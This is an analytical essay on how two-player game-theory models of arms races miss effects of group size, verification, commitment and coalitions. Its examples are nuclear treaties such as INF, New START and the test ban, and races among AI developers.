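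Another problem is that the models may not have understood the race. Pham and colleagues tested comprehension on a different small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Its answers were correct 97% of the time when recalling the rules, but only 22% when working out how a round changed the state of the race and 17% when working out expected payoffs. The GPT models' choices also depended heavily on the prompt's wording. When the prompt described a company's executive as very willing to take risks instead of very unwilling, unsafe choices rose by 50 percentage points for GPT-5-nano and 98 for GPT-5.4-nano. By comparison, the largest difference between group sizes was 11 points.

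These races show how two models behave under particular instructions, but we can learn very little about states from them. Five copies of one model are closer to one decision-maker consulted five times than to five governments with different histories and aims. Pham and colleagues sorted the sequences of moves in two-player races into eleven common patterns. Human players produced all eleven, while 95% of GPT-5-nano's sequences fitted three.

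### From students to governments

The experiments best support the prediction that groups find restraint harder to sustain as they grow, even when the gain from defecting and the patience required stay the same. Trust explains this better than patience does. Public goods games also support the prediction that restraint weakens when each member's share of a fixed benefit shrinks. The opposite prediction, that restraint gets easier when the total benefit grows with the group, holds only where cooperation was already rare.

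None of the experiments shows cooperation decaying exponentially with the number of players. In the high-return public goods games, people were as willing to start cooperating in a group of eight as in a pair, and Nosenzo and colleagues cite a review that found the decline in cooperation tapered off quickly in some studies. Several of the clearest contrasts are between pairs and slightly larger groups. If governments behave the same way, treating three countries as two would be more misleading than treating ten as nine.

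Governments may not behave the same way. Dawes calls dilemma experiments "lousy simulations" of the problems that motivate them, since the players are mostly American students in contrived situations. He thinks the experiments are better used to test general ideas about what makes people cooperate. On that view, the bad-apple explanation might apply to governments, but we shouldn't expect them to show the same 23-point gap found between pairs and groups of eight in Nottingham.

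Some laboratory conditions probably exaggerate the effect of group size. The Nottingham students could not talk to each other and did not know who was in their group, while governments know their rivals and negotiate with them for years. Dawes reports an experiment in which groups of eight played a dilemma once for substantial sums of money. About 31% cooperated when they could not discuss the game, compared with 72% when they could. This difference was larger than the one between groups of two and eight in Nottingham, even though talk should in theory have no effect in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Fox and Guyer (1978), in *“Public” Choice and Cooperation in n-Person Prisoner's Dilemma*, found that groups of four also cooperated more when everyone could see what each player had done than when they saw only how many had cooperated.

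Other features of these experiments could make their results too optimistic about cooperation between countries. The players have equal power, and the worst that can happen to them is a smaller payment. A Nottingham student who contributed everything while the others gave nothing lost less than 50 pence, and could usually try again in the next round. A government that disarms and is betrayed may not get another chance, so it could reasonably want far more trust in the others before cooperating than any of these students did.

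## What does the two-player model hide about verification?

In the repeated games described so far, every country sees who armed in the last round. Real governments rely on satellite pictures, spies' reports and inspections. These can miss a violation or raise a false alarm, and even a true alarm may not show which country is responsible. With two parties, identifying the violator is rarely a problem, because a country that has kept its own promise has only one suspect.

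### Somebody cheated, but who?

Suppose several countries have agreed not to build nuclear weapons, and the only evidence of cheating is the world price of uranium. The price may jump because a country has started a secret weapons programme, or only because power stations are buying more. Each country has a 5% chance of cheating in any year, independently of the others. The price always jumps if at least one country cheats, and jumps 5% of the time if none does. The table shows what a country that has not cheated should conclude from a jump.

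| Countries | Chance that somebody cheated | Chance that a particular rival cheated |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 51% | 51% |
| 3 | 68% | 35% |
| 5 | 82% | 22% |
| 10 | 92% | 12% |

In the group of ten, a government can be almost certain that at least one rival has cheated and still think each rival is probably innocent.

Firms in a cartel face the same problem. Each firm sees the market price but not its rivals' output, so when the price falls, it can't tell whether another firm sold too much or customers bought less. Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, showed how a cartel can still deter cheating. The firms restrict output as long as the price stays above a threshold. If it falls below, they compete for several periods before restricting output again. Price wars break out even when nobody has cheated, but if the firms ignored low prices, cheating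 would go unpunished.

The states in Zagare's race could use the same scheme. Suppose that they all arm for h rounds after an alarm and then refrain again. An alarm occurs with probability f if everybody refrains and with a higher probability, d, if one state arms. By arming, a state gains 1 − r/n immediately but raises the chance of a punishment by d − f. It will refrain if

δ(d − f)(V − δʰV) ≥ 1 − r/n

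where V is the value of all future rounds, starting from a round in which everybody refrains. The second bracket is the cost of a punishment, which postpones V by h rounds.

With r = 2, δ = 0.9, f = 5% and d = 50%, one round of arming after each alarm deters cheating among three states, but ten states need three rounds. Since nobody cheats in this equilibrium, every punishment follows a false alarm, which occurs about once in every twenty rounds of restraint.

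These figures assume that a violation is as visible in a group of ten as in a group of three. But a price reflects what everybody does, so one cheat among ten may barely move it. Even permanent punishment won't deter a state unless its arming raises the chance of an alarm from 5% to at least 10% in a race of three, or 18% in a race of ten. *An Anti-Folk Theorem for Large Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring* (2014) proves more generally that if no single player's move has much effect on the probability of any signal, then in every equilibrium the players play close to a one-round equilibrium in every round. However patient the players are, this rules out lasting restraint in a prisoner's dilemma once each player's influence on the signals is small enough, though more patient players may be able to sustain restraint on weaker evidence.

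### Punishing the innocent

Green and Porter's firms punish everybody because they don't know whom to punish. Countries that retaliate by arming also punish everybody, even when they know who cheated. A two-player model hides this because the cheat is the only country that retaliation can threaten. If A arms alone in Zagare's race, it gets 4/3, while B and C get 1/3 each. If B then arms too, A falls to 2/3 and C falls to −1/3. C has kept its promise, yet it loses as much from B's retaliation as A does and ends up worse off than either A or B. C also has to work out whether B is punishing a violation or committing one.

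Governments can direct other punishments at one country. When South Africa refused to let international inspectors into its reactors, the United States stopped exporting nuclear fuel to it. But a directed punishment requires evidence that identifies the violator. Game theorists call the relevant condition *pairwise full rank*, which roughly means that a violation by one player changes the pattern of signals differently from a violation by another. *Blackwell Equilibrium in Repeated Games* (2025) gives an example in which the condition fails because only two signals are possible. It fails for the same reason if governments observe only whether the uranium price is normal or high, but shipping records might reveal the buyer.

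It also helps if everybody sees the same evidence. *Using Private and Public Assessments in Security Information Sharing Agreements* (2016) studies a many-player prisoner's dilemma in which firms decide whether to share security information, and a central monitor publishes imperfect assessments. Because all the firms see the same assessments, they can start and stop punishments together. If they are patient enough, they can do better than they would in a single round, although they still sometimes punish when nobody has cheated.

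### Ninety inspections or ten

Two countries form one pair, five form ten, and ten form 45. If every country inspects every other, each pair needs two inspections. For the table, we assume that each inspection of a complying country has a 5% chance of giving a false alarm, independently of other inspections.

| Countries | Inspections if each inspects all the others | Chance that a given country gets a false alarm | Chance that any country does | Chance of a false alarm if a shared inspectorate visits each country once |
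|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 5% | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | 20 | 19% | 64% | 23% |
| 10 | 90 | 37% | 99% | 40% |

When ten countries inspect each other separately, at least one of them gets a false alarm almost every round, but an analyst who studied only one pair would conclude that false alarms are a minor nuisance.

A country could demand stronger evidence before raising an alarm, but it would then miss more violations. To keep the chance of any false alarm from nine rivals at 5%, it would have to cut the false-alarm rate per inspection to about 0.6%. If cheating shifts an inspector's measurement by two standard deviations, the stricter standard would lower the chance of catching a cheat from 64% to 30%.

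A shared inspectorate avoids most of the duplication. The largest is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons let the agency check that they are not diverting nuclear material to weapons, and it now does this in more than 180 countries. If 180 countries inspected each other separately, they would need more than 32,000 sets of inspections. A board of 35 governments reviews the inspectors' findings and decides whether a country has broken its obligations, so a country that makes an accusation does not also have to judge it.

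Saving money is probably the least important benefit, because inspections usually cost very little compared with arming or war (Coe and Vaynman 2019, *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*). False alarms are more serious because they expose countries to punishment even when they comply, which makes a deal harder to sustain.

Larger groups can also produce better evidence than a pair. If three independent teams inspect a country and an alarm requires two of them to agree, the false alarm rate falls from 5% per team to 0.7%, while the detection rate rises from 80% to 90%. Ten countries would then have only a 7% chance of any false alarm in a round, with 30 inspections instead of the 90 needed if every country inspected every other. Two rivals can't do this by themselves, because each has only one outside observer, and that observer has a stake in the result.

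The IAEA and its members have checked each other in this way. In 1993, American satellite photographs supported the agency's evidence that North Korea had made more plutonium than it admitted. In 2003, the agency found that documents apparently showing Iraq buying uranium from Niger were forged. But extra observers add little if they all make the same mistake. Before the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq hid much of its nuclear weapons programme from both American intelligence and the IAEA, whose inspectors were visiting the sites Iraq had declared.

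### When inspection is itself a threat

Coe and Vaynman think the usual explanation for the rarity of arms control, fear of secret cheating, is incomplete because a country can prove that it is complying by letting its rival inspect it. In their view, the usual obstacle is that inspectors would also learn other information.

In their model, state A offers concessions to state B as long as it has no evidence that B is arming. Monitoring has to meet two requirements:

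- *Transparency*: A must be likely enough to catch B that a secret weapons programme isn't worth the risk. The minimum chance of detection is higher if B could build the weapon quickly, or if the weapon would greatly change the balance of power.
- *Security*: B must not reveal so much that A would rather use the information to attack or out-arm B than keep to the deal. This puts a maximum on how open B can be.

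No deal is possible if A needs to see more to check B's compliance than B can safely reveal. If inspectors learned nothing of military value, B could allow any amount of inspection, and some deal would be possible no matter how much B was tempted to cheat. B doesn't have to open up at all if A's own spies and satellites already show A enough to check compliance.

Coe and Vaynman use this to explain why the great powers limited battleships between the world wars but not armies or air forces. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so governments could rely on spies and newspapers to monitor construction. The number of countries made little difference, since every country's spies could see a half-built battleship. Limits on aircraft would have required inspections, because a factory that made civilian planes could quickly switch to bombers.

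The formal model has two states, but a third state that receives the same information can make a deal impossible. Suppose A and C both want to verify B's compliance.

| Who receives the information | Lowest chance of detection it will accept | Highest chance at which B is safe from it |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 50% |

B could make a deal with A at 65% openness, or with C at 45%. But if A and C receive the same reports, no level of openness works, because A insists on at least 60% and B cannot safely show C more than 50%. An analyst who looked at each pair separately would expect two deals, but a shared inspection allows none. Giving A and C different reports would solve this only if B could rely on A not to pass its report to C.

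The third state can be a friendly one. In the early 1930s, British officials opposed inspections partly because of what France would learn from them. Britain had promised in the Locarno treaty to help defend France against Germany, but its stocks of war material were so low that the minister in charge of the navy spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard". If the French found out, they would stop relying on the promise. The United States had the more conventional worry that inspections would show Japan too much about American defences in the Philippines.

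In principle, a neutral inspectorate removes the conflict between transparency and security, because it can see everything and report only whether a country is complying. Coe and Vaynman warn that this works only if both sides trust the inspectorate to be impartial and keep secrets. Iraq had reason to distrust the United Nations teams searching for its banned weapons after the Gulf War, because the CIA had penetrated them and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. The office that had hidden the weapons also protected Saddam Hussein, so a thorough inspection would have exposed his security arrangements. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. American officials took this as evidence that it had something to hide, and the United States invaded in 2003.

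The risk of a leak grows with the number of members. If each of nine other countries had a 5% chance of penetrating the inspectorate, the country under inspection would face a 37% chance that at least one of them succeeded. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran limited what could leak by providing for close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but not of military bases, where inspectors might have gathered information useful for planning an attack. In June 2025, Israel, which had never been a party to the deal, and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites. Iran then suspended its cooperation with the IAEA. A government that fears such attacks will be reluctant to let inspectors in, although the bombing does not prove that anyone misused inspection data.

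Better technology can also reduce the conflict. For the 1987 missile treaty, American negotiators devised a sensor that would show whether a missile leaving a Soviet factory was of the banned type, without revealing the design of the other missiles made there.

### Does it help to know how strong a rival is?

The sensor provided information about compliance but very little about capability, meaning how advanced a country's weapons are. Information about capability can make a race either safer or more dangerous, according to Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*. Their model is Armstrong and colleagues' race with two states and some luck, so the state with the better performance (capability minus safety) doesn't always win. If a state's performance is better than its rival's by an amount x, it wins with probability

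1/(1 + e^(−mx))

The number m measures how decisive a lead is. With a lead of 0.5, a state wins 62% of the time if m is 1 and 95% of the time if m is 6.

If capabilities become public, two states that are far apart have less reason to cut safety, because the result is hardly in doubt. But two states that are close learn that they are, and cut safety to get ahead. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the first effect is stronger unless the race is very decisive. In the case they plot, public information is safer than private information when m, the decisiveness of the race, is below 6 and more dangerous when it is above 6. The race is safest when states don't even know their own strength, because then no state knows whether it needs to cut corners.

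They find examples of both effects in the Cold War. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union had hundreds of long-range missiles, and the United States hurried to catch up. By the time it learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 such missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Accurate information might have slowed that race, but it sped up the race to put a satellite into orbit. The launch of Sputnik in 1957 revealed that the Soviet Union was slightly ahead, and President Eisenhower, who had given speed a low priority, gave it a higher one. South Africa avoided provoking its rivals by keeping its nuclear weapons secret, and had built six by 1990.

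The finding that publicity usually makes a race safer may not hold for larger groups. If each competitor's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere in a range, the top two are within a tenth of that range of each other 19% of the time with two competitors, 41% with five and 65% with ten. Publishing everyone's capability is therefore more likely to reveal a close race when there are more competitors. In the original model without luck, publicity adds more danger with five teams than with two when capability matters a lot (μ = 4), but not when it matters less (μ = 2).

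### Seeing a rival's progress too late

Some agreements cannot be verified while capability stays secret. If AI developers promise to advance only as fast as safety research, nobody can check the promise without knowing how advanced their systems are. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of two firms that pace themselves this way, each firm can respond to the other immediately. They also consider a version in which a firm's progress stays hidden until it releases a new system, after a fixed lag. A firm can then build up a lead by racing in secret. By the time its rival notices and starts racing too, it is too late to remove that lead.

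The harm from the lag depends on the hazard, the rate at which disasters occur once AI is ahead of safety research. If the hazard is constant, the same two cutoffs apply. Below the lower cutoff, pacing fails even with a very short lag. Above the upper cutoff, pacing is possible with any lag, because a secret lead isn't worth the danger. Between them, pacing is possible only if the lag is short enough.

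With the earlier values (α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5), the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. If the firms discount the future at a rate of 3, the longest lag that allows pacing is 0.09 units of time when the hazard is 0.6, 0.27 when it is 0.75, and 0.61 when it is 0.9. For comparison, a firm that races while its rival stands still doubles its profit in about 0.35 units. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the firms could shorten the lag. In a larger group, pacing would be possible only if even the most secretive firm revealed its progress soon enough.

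*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents a related model in which firms can permanently stop development. If every stop is visible immediately, competition cannot push the technology beyond a certain point, however many firms there are, because each firm knows that if it stops there, the others will see it and stop too. If news travels slowly, two firms may both race until disaster strikes. Delays could also add up in larger groups. If each of ten firms waited to hear that the previous one had stopped, and the news took a month on average, the tenth would hear after an average of nine months.

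A modest improvement in monitoring could also destroy an agreement that a large improvement would strengthen. Suppose two firms plan to stop on the same day, but each suspects that the other might be reckless enough never to stop. If news that a rival has stopped arrives fast, a firm loses little by racing on until it gets that news, so the plan fails. In one of the paper's examples, the firms discount the future at 10% a year and each thinks there is a 92% chance that the other is reckless. If news takes more than about 28 months on average, stopping together is an equilibrium, although racing forever is one too. If it takes between 7 and 28 months, every equilibrium ends in disaster. If it takes less than 7 months, a firm is willing to stop first, because a rival that isn't reckless will soon find out and follow.

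### How many parties should verify an AI agreement?

Abraham and colleagues discuss verification as a problem for the United States and China, each of which needs a way to show the other that it is holding back.

If an agreement covered only two countries, it would be easy to tell who had broken it, but inspecting those two countries might not be enough. A company based in either one could train its AI system in a data centre in a third country. Inspectors there would also have to distinguish banned work from ordinary business, since the same computers can do both. Limits on aircraft failed between the world wars for much the same reason.

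Other researchers, cited by Abraham and colleagues, have proposed a global consortium to verify that AI development is safe, with real-time access to the most advanced systems. It could cover data centres in many countries and give all its members the same evidence. But if every member government had that access, each would learn how strong the leading developers were and perhaps how to copy their work, so the countries with the most advanced systems would have the most to lose by joining. Those countries would more easily accept a small inspectorate that told members only whether each developer was within the agreed limit. The other members would then have to trust its judgement without seeing most of the evidence.

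## What does the two-player model hide about commitment?

Inspectors can find out whether a country has kept its promise, but they can't give it a reason to do so. In a single round with the payoffs 40, 20, 0 and −20, a binding promise by A alone leaves A with −20. A conditional promise works much better. If a treaty binds A only when it also binds B, then B gets 20 by signing and 0 by refusing, so B signs. Signing is safe for both, since the treaty has no force until both have signed. With only two players, the only remaining task is to make the treaty as hard to break as possible.

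When there is a third country, a promise to one rival also limits what a country can do against another. Suppose the missiles A gives up in a treaty with B would be worth v to it against C, which has signed nothing. A gets 20 from the treaty and v from an arms race with B. Once v rises above 20, A wants to leave, even if B has kept every promise. If v reaches 25, a treaty that A could not leave would make it 5 worse off in every round. A may therefore refuse to sign such a treaty, and B has less reason to rely on one that A can leave.

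### The end of the INF Treaty

The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union let either party leave on six months' notice. In 2014 the United States concluded that Russia had developed a banned cruise missile, the 9M729. Russia denied that the missile existed, and later denied that it could fly far enough to break the treaty. The United States gave notice in February 2019 and left in August. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Withdrawal from the INF Treaty* (2019), President Trump cited both Russia's violation and the disadvantage of facing China, which the treaty did not bind. China had deployed thousands of land-based missiles of the kinds the United States had given up.

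Russia's violation would have been reason enough to leave the INF Treaty, but some officials also wanted to leave because of China. John Bolton, Trump's national security adviser, had made that case in a 2014 article, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Withdrawal* (2018). When Trump announced the decision in October 2018, he said he would reconsider only if both Russia and China limited their forces (Cameron, *What the INF Treaty means for the U.S. and Europe*, 2019). In a formal ultimatum six weeks later, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo demanded only that Russia comply. A model with only the United States and Russia as players can explain Pompeo's condition but not Trump's, which also depended on China.

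It is harder to say how much the treaty disadvantaged the United States in Asia. It banned only land-based missiles, so the United States could put any number on ships and aircraft. In the example, v is therefore only the extra value of having missiles on land. Supporters of withdrawal told Congress's researchers that mobile land-based missiles were cheaper and less vulnerable. Critics answered that the United States had few places in Asia to put them. Japan, an American ally within range of Chinese missiles, called the withdrawal "undesirable".

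Russia had neighbours with such missiles too. *RIP INF*, from CISAC, a security research centre at Stanford University, argues that Russia did not need to match them and could have given notice and left the treaty openly if it found the situation intolerable.

China continued to complicate commitments between the United States and Russia after the treaty ended. President Putin promised that Russia would deploy intermediate-range missiles in Europe or Asia only after the United States had done so in the same region. He made this promise to one rival, but an American missile sent to Asia because of China would also release Russia from it there. In August 2025 the Russian foreign ministry ended this moratorium, citing, among other reasons, an American launcher in the Philippines.

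### New START and the talks that followed

New START, signed in 2010, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. Before it expired on 5 February 2026, Putin offered to respect its limits for another year if the United States did the same. In the two-player game, a promise like this solves the problem. Trump turned the offer down. He had already said that a better agreement would probably need "a couple of other players involved" (Arms Control Association, *Trump on New START*, 2026). The day before the treaty expired, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that true arms control was impossible without China (Kimball, *The End of New START Requires A More Coherent Approach*, 2026).

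American opponents of New START argued that it left the United States with too few weapons to deter Russia and China together, according to the Cyprus Mail's *Trump rejects Putin offer of one-year extension of New START deployment limits* (2026). Suppose that deterring both means matching their combined arsenals, that China has 500 warheads, and that Russia wants as many as the United States. No treaty between the United States and Russia can then satisfy both, because each time Russia catches up, the United States wants another 500. But deterrence may require only enough surviving warheads to retaliate after an attack, in which case the objection is much weaker.

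On 19 November 2026, the presidents of the three countries met in Shenzhen and announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their statement included no steps to limit arsenals, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). The next day Sergei Ryabkov, Russia's deputy foreign minister, said there were no grounds to expect formal talks, either with the United States alone or among all three, the Russian newspaper Kommersant (2026) reported. The three countries, with Britain and France, have held a nuclear dialogue since 2010 without tangible results on arms control, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026).

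Part of the difficulty is that the governments have set incompatible conditions. The United States wants China included in any new limits, but China has traditionally refused to take part in arms control until the United States and Russia make deep cuts. Whichever side moves first gives up its own condition. A single treaty could commit all three countries at once, but only if China dropped its demand that the others go first. Xi Jinping did not repeat that demand in his Shenzhen statement, although this may mean very little.

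### Escape clauses

A treaty can also let its members respond to an outsider's buildup. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 limited the cruisers, destroyers and submarines of Britain, the United States and Japan, while France and Italy stayed out of that part. If one of the three decided that an outsider's shipbuilding threatened its security, it could exceed its limits, and the other two could then build more in proportion. Britain could therefore respond to France without giving up its bargain with the United States and Japan.

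Such a clause can deter the outsider as well as protect the members. In the variation on Zagare's race, two states that refrain while the third arms get −1/6 each. If A and B bind themselves unconditionally, C gets 4/3 by arming and 1 by refraining, so it arms. If the treaty instead releases A and B as soon as C arms, both will then arm, and all three states will get 0. If C expects this, it does better to refrain, although it has promised nothing.

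With Zagare's original payoffs, the same clause would deter C but would be more dangerous to use. Once the clause released A and B, both would be tempted to arm, and their payoffs would fall from 1/3 to 0. If C armed by mistake, or because its government did not believe the threat, A and B would be better off without the clause.

The second London treaty shows how much an outsider can influence the limits that members of an agreement observe. Britain, the United States and France signed it in 1936, after Japan had walked out of the talks. The treaty limited battleship guns to 14 inches, but the limit would rise to 16 inches if Japan had not accepted it by April 1937. Japan refused. Britain had already begun building ships with 14-inch guns, while the United States, which had waited, changed its design to 16. In 1938 Japan would not say whether it was building battleships above the treaty's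 limit of 35,000 tons, so the members raised the limit to 45,000. Japan was actually building ships of more than 60,000 tons. The agreement survived, but it no longer restrained its members very much.

The INF Treaty had no such clause, so the United States could respond to China only by withdrawing. An exception for Asia might have preserved the ban in Europe. The negotiators had considered letting each side keep 100 warheads outside Europe but chose a worldwide ban, partly because mobile missiles in Asia could be moved to Europe.

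### How many signatures should a treaty need?

A treaty between two countries needs both signatures. With more countries, the negotiators have to choose how many must join before the treaty takes effect. Suppose five states have Zagare's payoffs with r = 2, so that without a treaty they all arm and each get 0. The table shows what happens if a treaty binds its signers only once a certain number have signed.

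| Signatures needed | Each signer's payoff if exactly that many sign | Payoff to each state outside | Everyone's payoff if one signer refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | – | 0 |

In every row, the treaty takes effect only if every signer joins. If one of the three signers in the first row refuses, that state gets 0 instead of 0.2. It loses the benefit of the other two states' restraint as well as its own, so signing is worthwhile even though refraining alone never is. Without the threshold, the state could stay out and still benefit from the others' restraint.

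With a threshold of three or four, states can still disagree about who has to sign, since each would prefer to stay outside the treaty. Signing can never hurt a state when the threshold is five, because it refrains only if all the others do, and if any of them refuses, it is no worse off than before. It doesn't have to trust the others, provided that the treaty is binding once it takes effect.

The drawback is that a single refusal can block the treaty. The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in 1996, would ban all nuclear explosions, but it takes effect only when 44 named states have ratified it. These are the states that had nuclear reactors and took part in the final negotiations. At the end of 2023, nine of the 44 ratifications were missing, including those of the United States, China and India. Russia had withdrawn its ratification that year to match the United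 States, which had signed but never ratified. If each of the 44 governments had an independent 95% chance of ratifying, the chance that all of them would ratify would be only about 10%.

Most governments have refrained from testing anyway. But the treaty's on-site inspections cannot begin until it takes effect. They would be useful now, because American officials accuse China of resuming testing.

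Other treaties have set lower thresholds. The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty needed ratification by the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and any 40 other states, and took effect in 1970. France and China, which both had nuclear weapons, did not join until 1992, so a rule requiring all five nuclear powers would have delayed the treaty by 22 years. The 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons needed ratification by any 50 states, and took effect in 2021 with no nuclear-armed members. A low threshold makes it easier for a treaty to take effect, but for arms control it matters more which countries have joined.

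### When does a promise by one party help?

All these devices make one country's restraint depend on that of others. An unconditional promise cannot change a rival's choice in a one-round prisoner's dilemma, though it can in a stag hunt. It can also help in a race where each competitor chooses how fast to go. According to the Harris School of Public Policy, rivals in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model should respond to a credible promise to slow down by slowing down too, and the firm that makes the promise sometimes benefits. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues claim only that commitment devices can improve welfare "in some environments".

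The simplified example based on their model suggests why the environment matters. In it, firms divide a budget between speed and safety. Suppose one firm irrevocably moves 30% of its speed spending to safety, and its rivals then choose their best replies.

| Firms | Change in each rival's spending on speed | Payoff to the firm that commits | Chance that the winner's AGI is safe |
|---|---|---|---|
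| 2 | −10% | 0.071 → 0.086 | 35.7% → 38.4% |
| 3 | −4% | −0.493 → −0.500 | 21.7% → 23.0% |
| 4 | −2% | −0.688 → −0.694 | 15.6% → 16.3% |

The rivals slow down because they are now more likely to win, so each has more to lose from building an unsafe AGI itself. With one rival, this response is large enough to leave the firm that makes the commitment better off. With two or three, the commitment still makes the race slightly safer, but the firm is worse off. A cut of 10% instead of 30% would still benefit it slightly. In Gan's model, rivals can speed up instead when there are enough of them.

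In the race between two firms, if one firm promises to slow down, its rival will slow down too only if it believes the firm cannot break that promise. Once the rival has slowed down, the firm that made the promise could raise its payoff from 0.086 to 0.118 by speeding up again.

*Against racing to AGI* argues that racing makes opponents more likely to race, so a country that races partly creates the threat it fears.

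### Anthropic's promise to pause

In 2023 the AI company Anthropic published a policy under which it would pause developing and deploying its models if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. It dropped this commitment on 24 February 2026, in version 3.0 of the policy. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to a collective action problem. The overall risk depends on every developer, and if one paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The company that paused would also lose its ability to do safety research.

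In an accompanying post, Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons. It had been hard to tell whether a model had crossed one of the policy's danger thresholds, which weakened the case for asking others to act. Governments had been slow to regulate. Some of the strongest safeguards, such as protecting its models from theft by the most capable state hackers, might be impossible for one company to achieve alone.

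This is an imperfect test of the prediction that rivals will slow down, because Anthropic never had to pause under the policy and nobody could observe a response. The promise also had an escape clause, much like those in the London naval treaties. As Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research organisation GovAI, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same capabilities without equivalent safeguards. A rival that knew about the clause had little reason to believe that Anthropic would stay behind.

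The policy did influence other companies' safety policies. Anthropic says OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, and Williams and Freund count eleven other companies that have done so. This shows that companies will copy a published safety policy, which is a much smaller sacrifice than slowing down.

Anthropic's argument that pausing alone could make the world less safe assumes that it is more careful than the companies it would leave behind and that they would not slow down much. Suppose four developers are equally likely to build AGI first. The most careful one has a 60% chance of making it safe, and each of the others has a 10% chance. The overall chance of a safe AGI is 22.5%. If the careful developer drops out and the others change nothing, it falls to 10%. The pause improves safety only if the other three more than double their own chances in response.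 In the simplified example, all firms are equally careful, so the same pause makes the race slightly safer. A company has an obvious interest in believing it is the careful one, and outsiders would need evidence that it is before accepting the argument.

Williams and Freund agree that the collective action problem is real, but they worry that the change makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies will use it as an excuse to weaken their own policies. They also argue that if only collective action can solve the problem, Anthropic should push harder for regulation. On balance, they think it is better for the company to admit a constraint than to leave in place a promise it would not honour. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, likewise criticises Anthropic for giving up hard commitments but prefers that it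 do so openly rather than silently.

Version 3.0 replaced the promise to pause with narrower ones that depend on competitors. Anthropic would delay a highly capable model until it could make a strong argument that catastrophic risk was contained, but only while it had clear evidence of a significant lead. It would also delay such a model to match its competitors' safety measures if it had strong evidence that every competitor with a comparable model, or about to have one, could make a strong argument that its own risks were contained. One careless competitor could keep this second promise from taking effect, just as one country can with the test ban. Unlike the test ban, the promise does not name the parties it depends on, and Anthropic itself judges whether they have met the condition.

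## What does the two-player model hide about coalitions?

The nuclear test ban cannot take effect until all 44 named states ratify it. If some of those states gained enough from one another's restraint, they could go ahead without the rest. A two-player model cannot represent such a group, because any group larger than one country includes everyone. It also cannot represent a country that stays outside a treaty and profits from it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, when a group has only two members and they can coordinate, neither can free-ride unless the other is in effect an altruist.

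### When a few can go ahead

Suppose that m of n states refrain and the rest arm. With Zagare's payoffs, each of the m gets rm/n − 1, where r is the benefit-cost ratio. This is better than the 0 that every state gets in an all-out race if

m > n/r

The political scientist Norman Schofield called a group that meets this condition but does not include every player a *cooperative coalition*. In Zagare's race n/r is 1.5, so two states are enough, and they get 1/3 each while the third gets 4/3. With ten states and r = 2, at least six must refrain. In a two-player prisoner's dilemma r lies between 1 and 2, so n/r is also between 1 and 2, and the smallest group that gains by refraining is always both players.

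The coalition's members gain as a group, but each is still tempted to arm. Either of the two states in Zagare's race could raise its payoff from 1/3 to 2/3 by arming while the other refrained. Zagare suggests that a coalition might form anyway if a shock drove two states together. His examples include the American- and Chinese-backed factions that cooperated in Angola in 1975 to stop the Soviet-backed side. But those factions were joining forces against a third party, not agreeing to disarm.

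### Buying in the rest

Schofield (1975) argued in *A Game Theoretic Analysis of Olson's Game of Collective Action* that a coalition above a certain size must keep growing until it includes everyone. Zagare's race shows why. The three payoffs add up to 2 when A and B refrain and C arms, but to 3 when all three refrain. A and B could each transfer 1/3 to C in return for joining them. They would then have 2/3 each and C would have 5/3, which is better for all three than the outcome where C arms.

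The same reasoning works for any number of states. A newcomer loses 1 − r/n by refraining, and each of the m existing members gains r/n. The members can cover the newcomer's loss if

mr/n > 1 − r/n

which is the same as m + 1 > n/r. Every cooperative coalition meets this condition, so it can always afford one more member.

The argument assumes that payoffs are transferable, meaning that states can pay each other in something like money, which can be finely divided and is worth as much to the receiver as to the giver. Security doesn't fit this description well. The argument also assumes that states keep their bargains. If A and B pay C in advance, C can take the money and arm. If they promise to pay later, C has to trust them. A and B could also each still gain by arming themselves.

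Even if all bargains hold, no state wants to go first. C will accept anything above 4/3, and A and B will agree as long as each keeps more than 1/3, so C could end up with anything between 4/3 and 7/3. Schofield's theory does not determine where in that range the bargain will fall. But even at the bottom of that range, A and B get only 5/6 each, so the last state to join always does better than the founders. The theory explains how an existing coalition grows, but not why any state would start one.

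Hardin's theorem that universal restraint would win a majority vote is related to these coalitions. Suppose that ten states have an r of 1.2. Universal restraint gives each of them 0.2. If only four refrain, the six that arm get 0.48 each and would outvote the other four. Hardin's theorem covers only "realizable" outcomes, which presumably rules this one out, because each of the four states that refrain gets −0.52 and could be sure of at least 0 by arming. Once we exclude such cases, the only alternatives left are universal arming and the outcomes in which those who refrain at least break even, and universal restraint always beats these with Zagare's payoffs.

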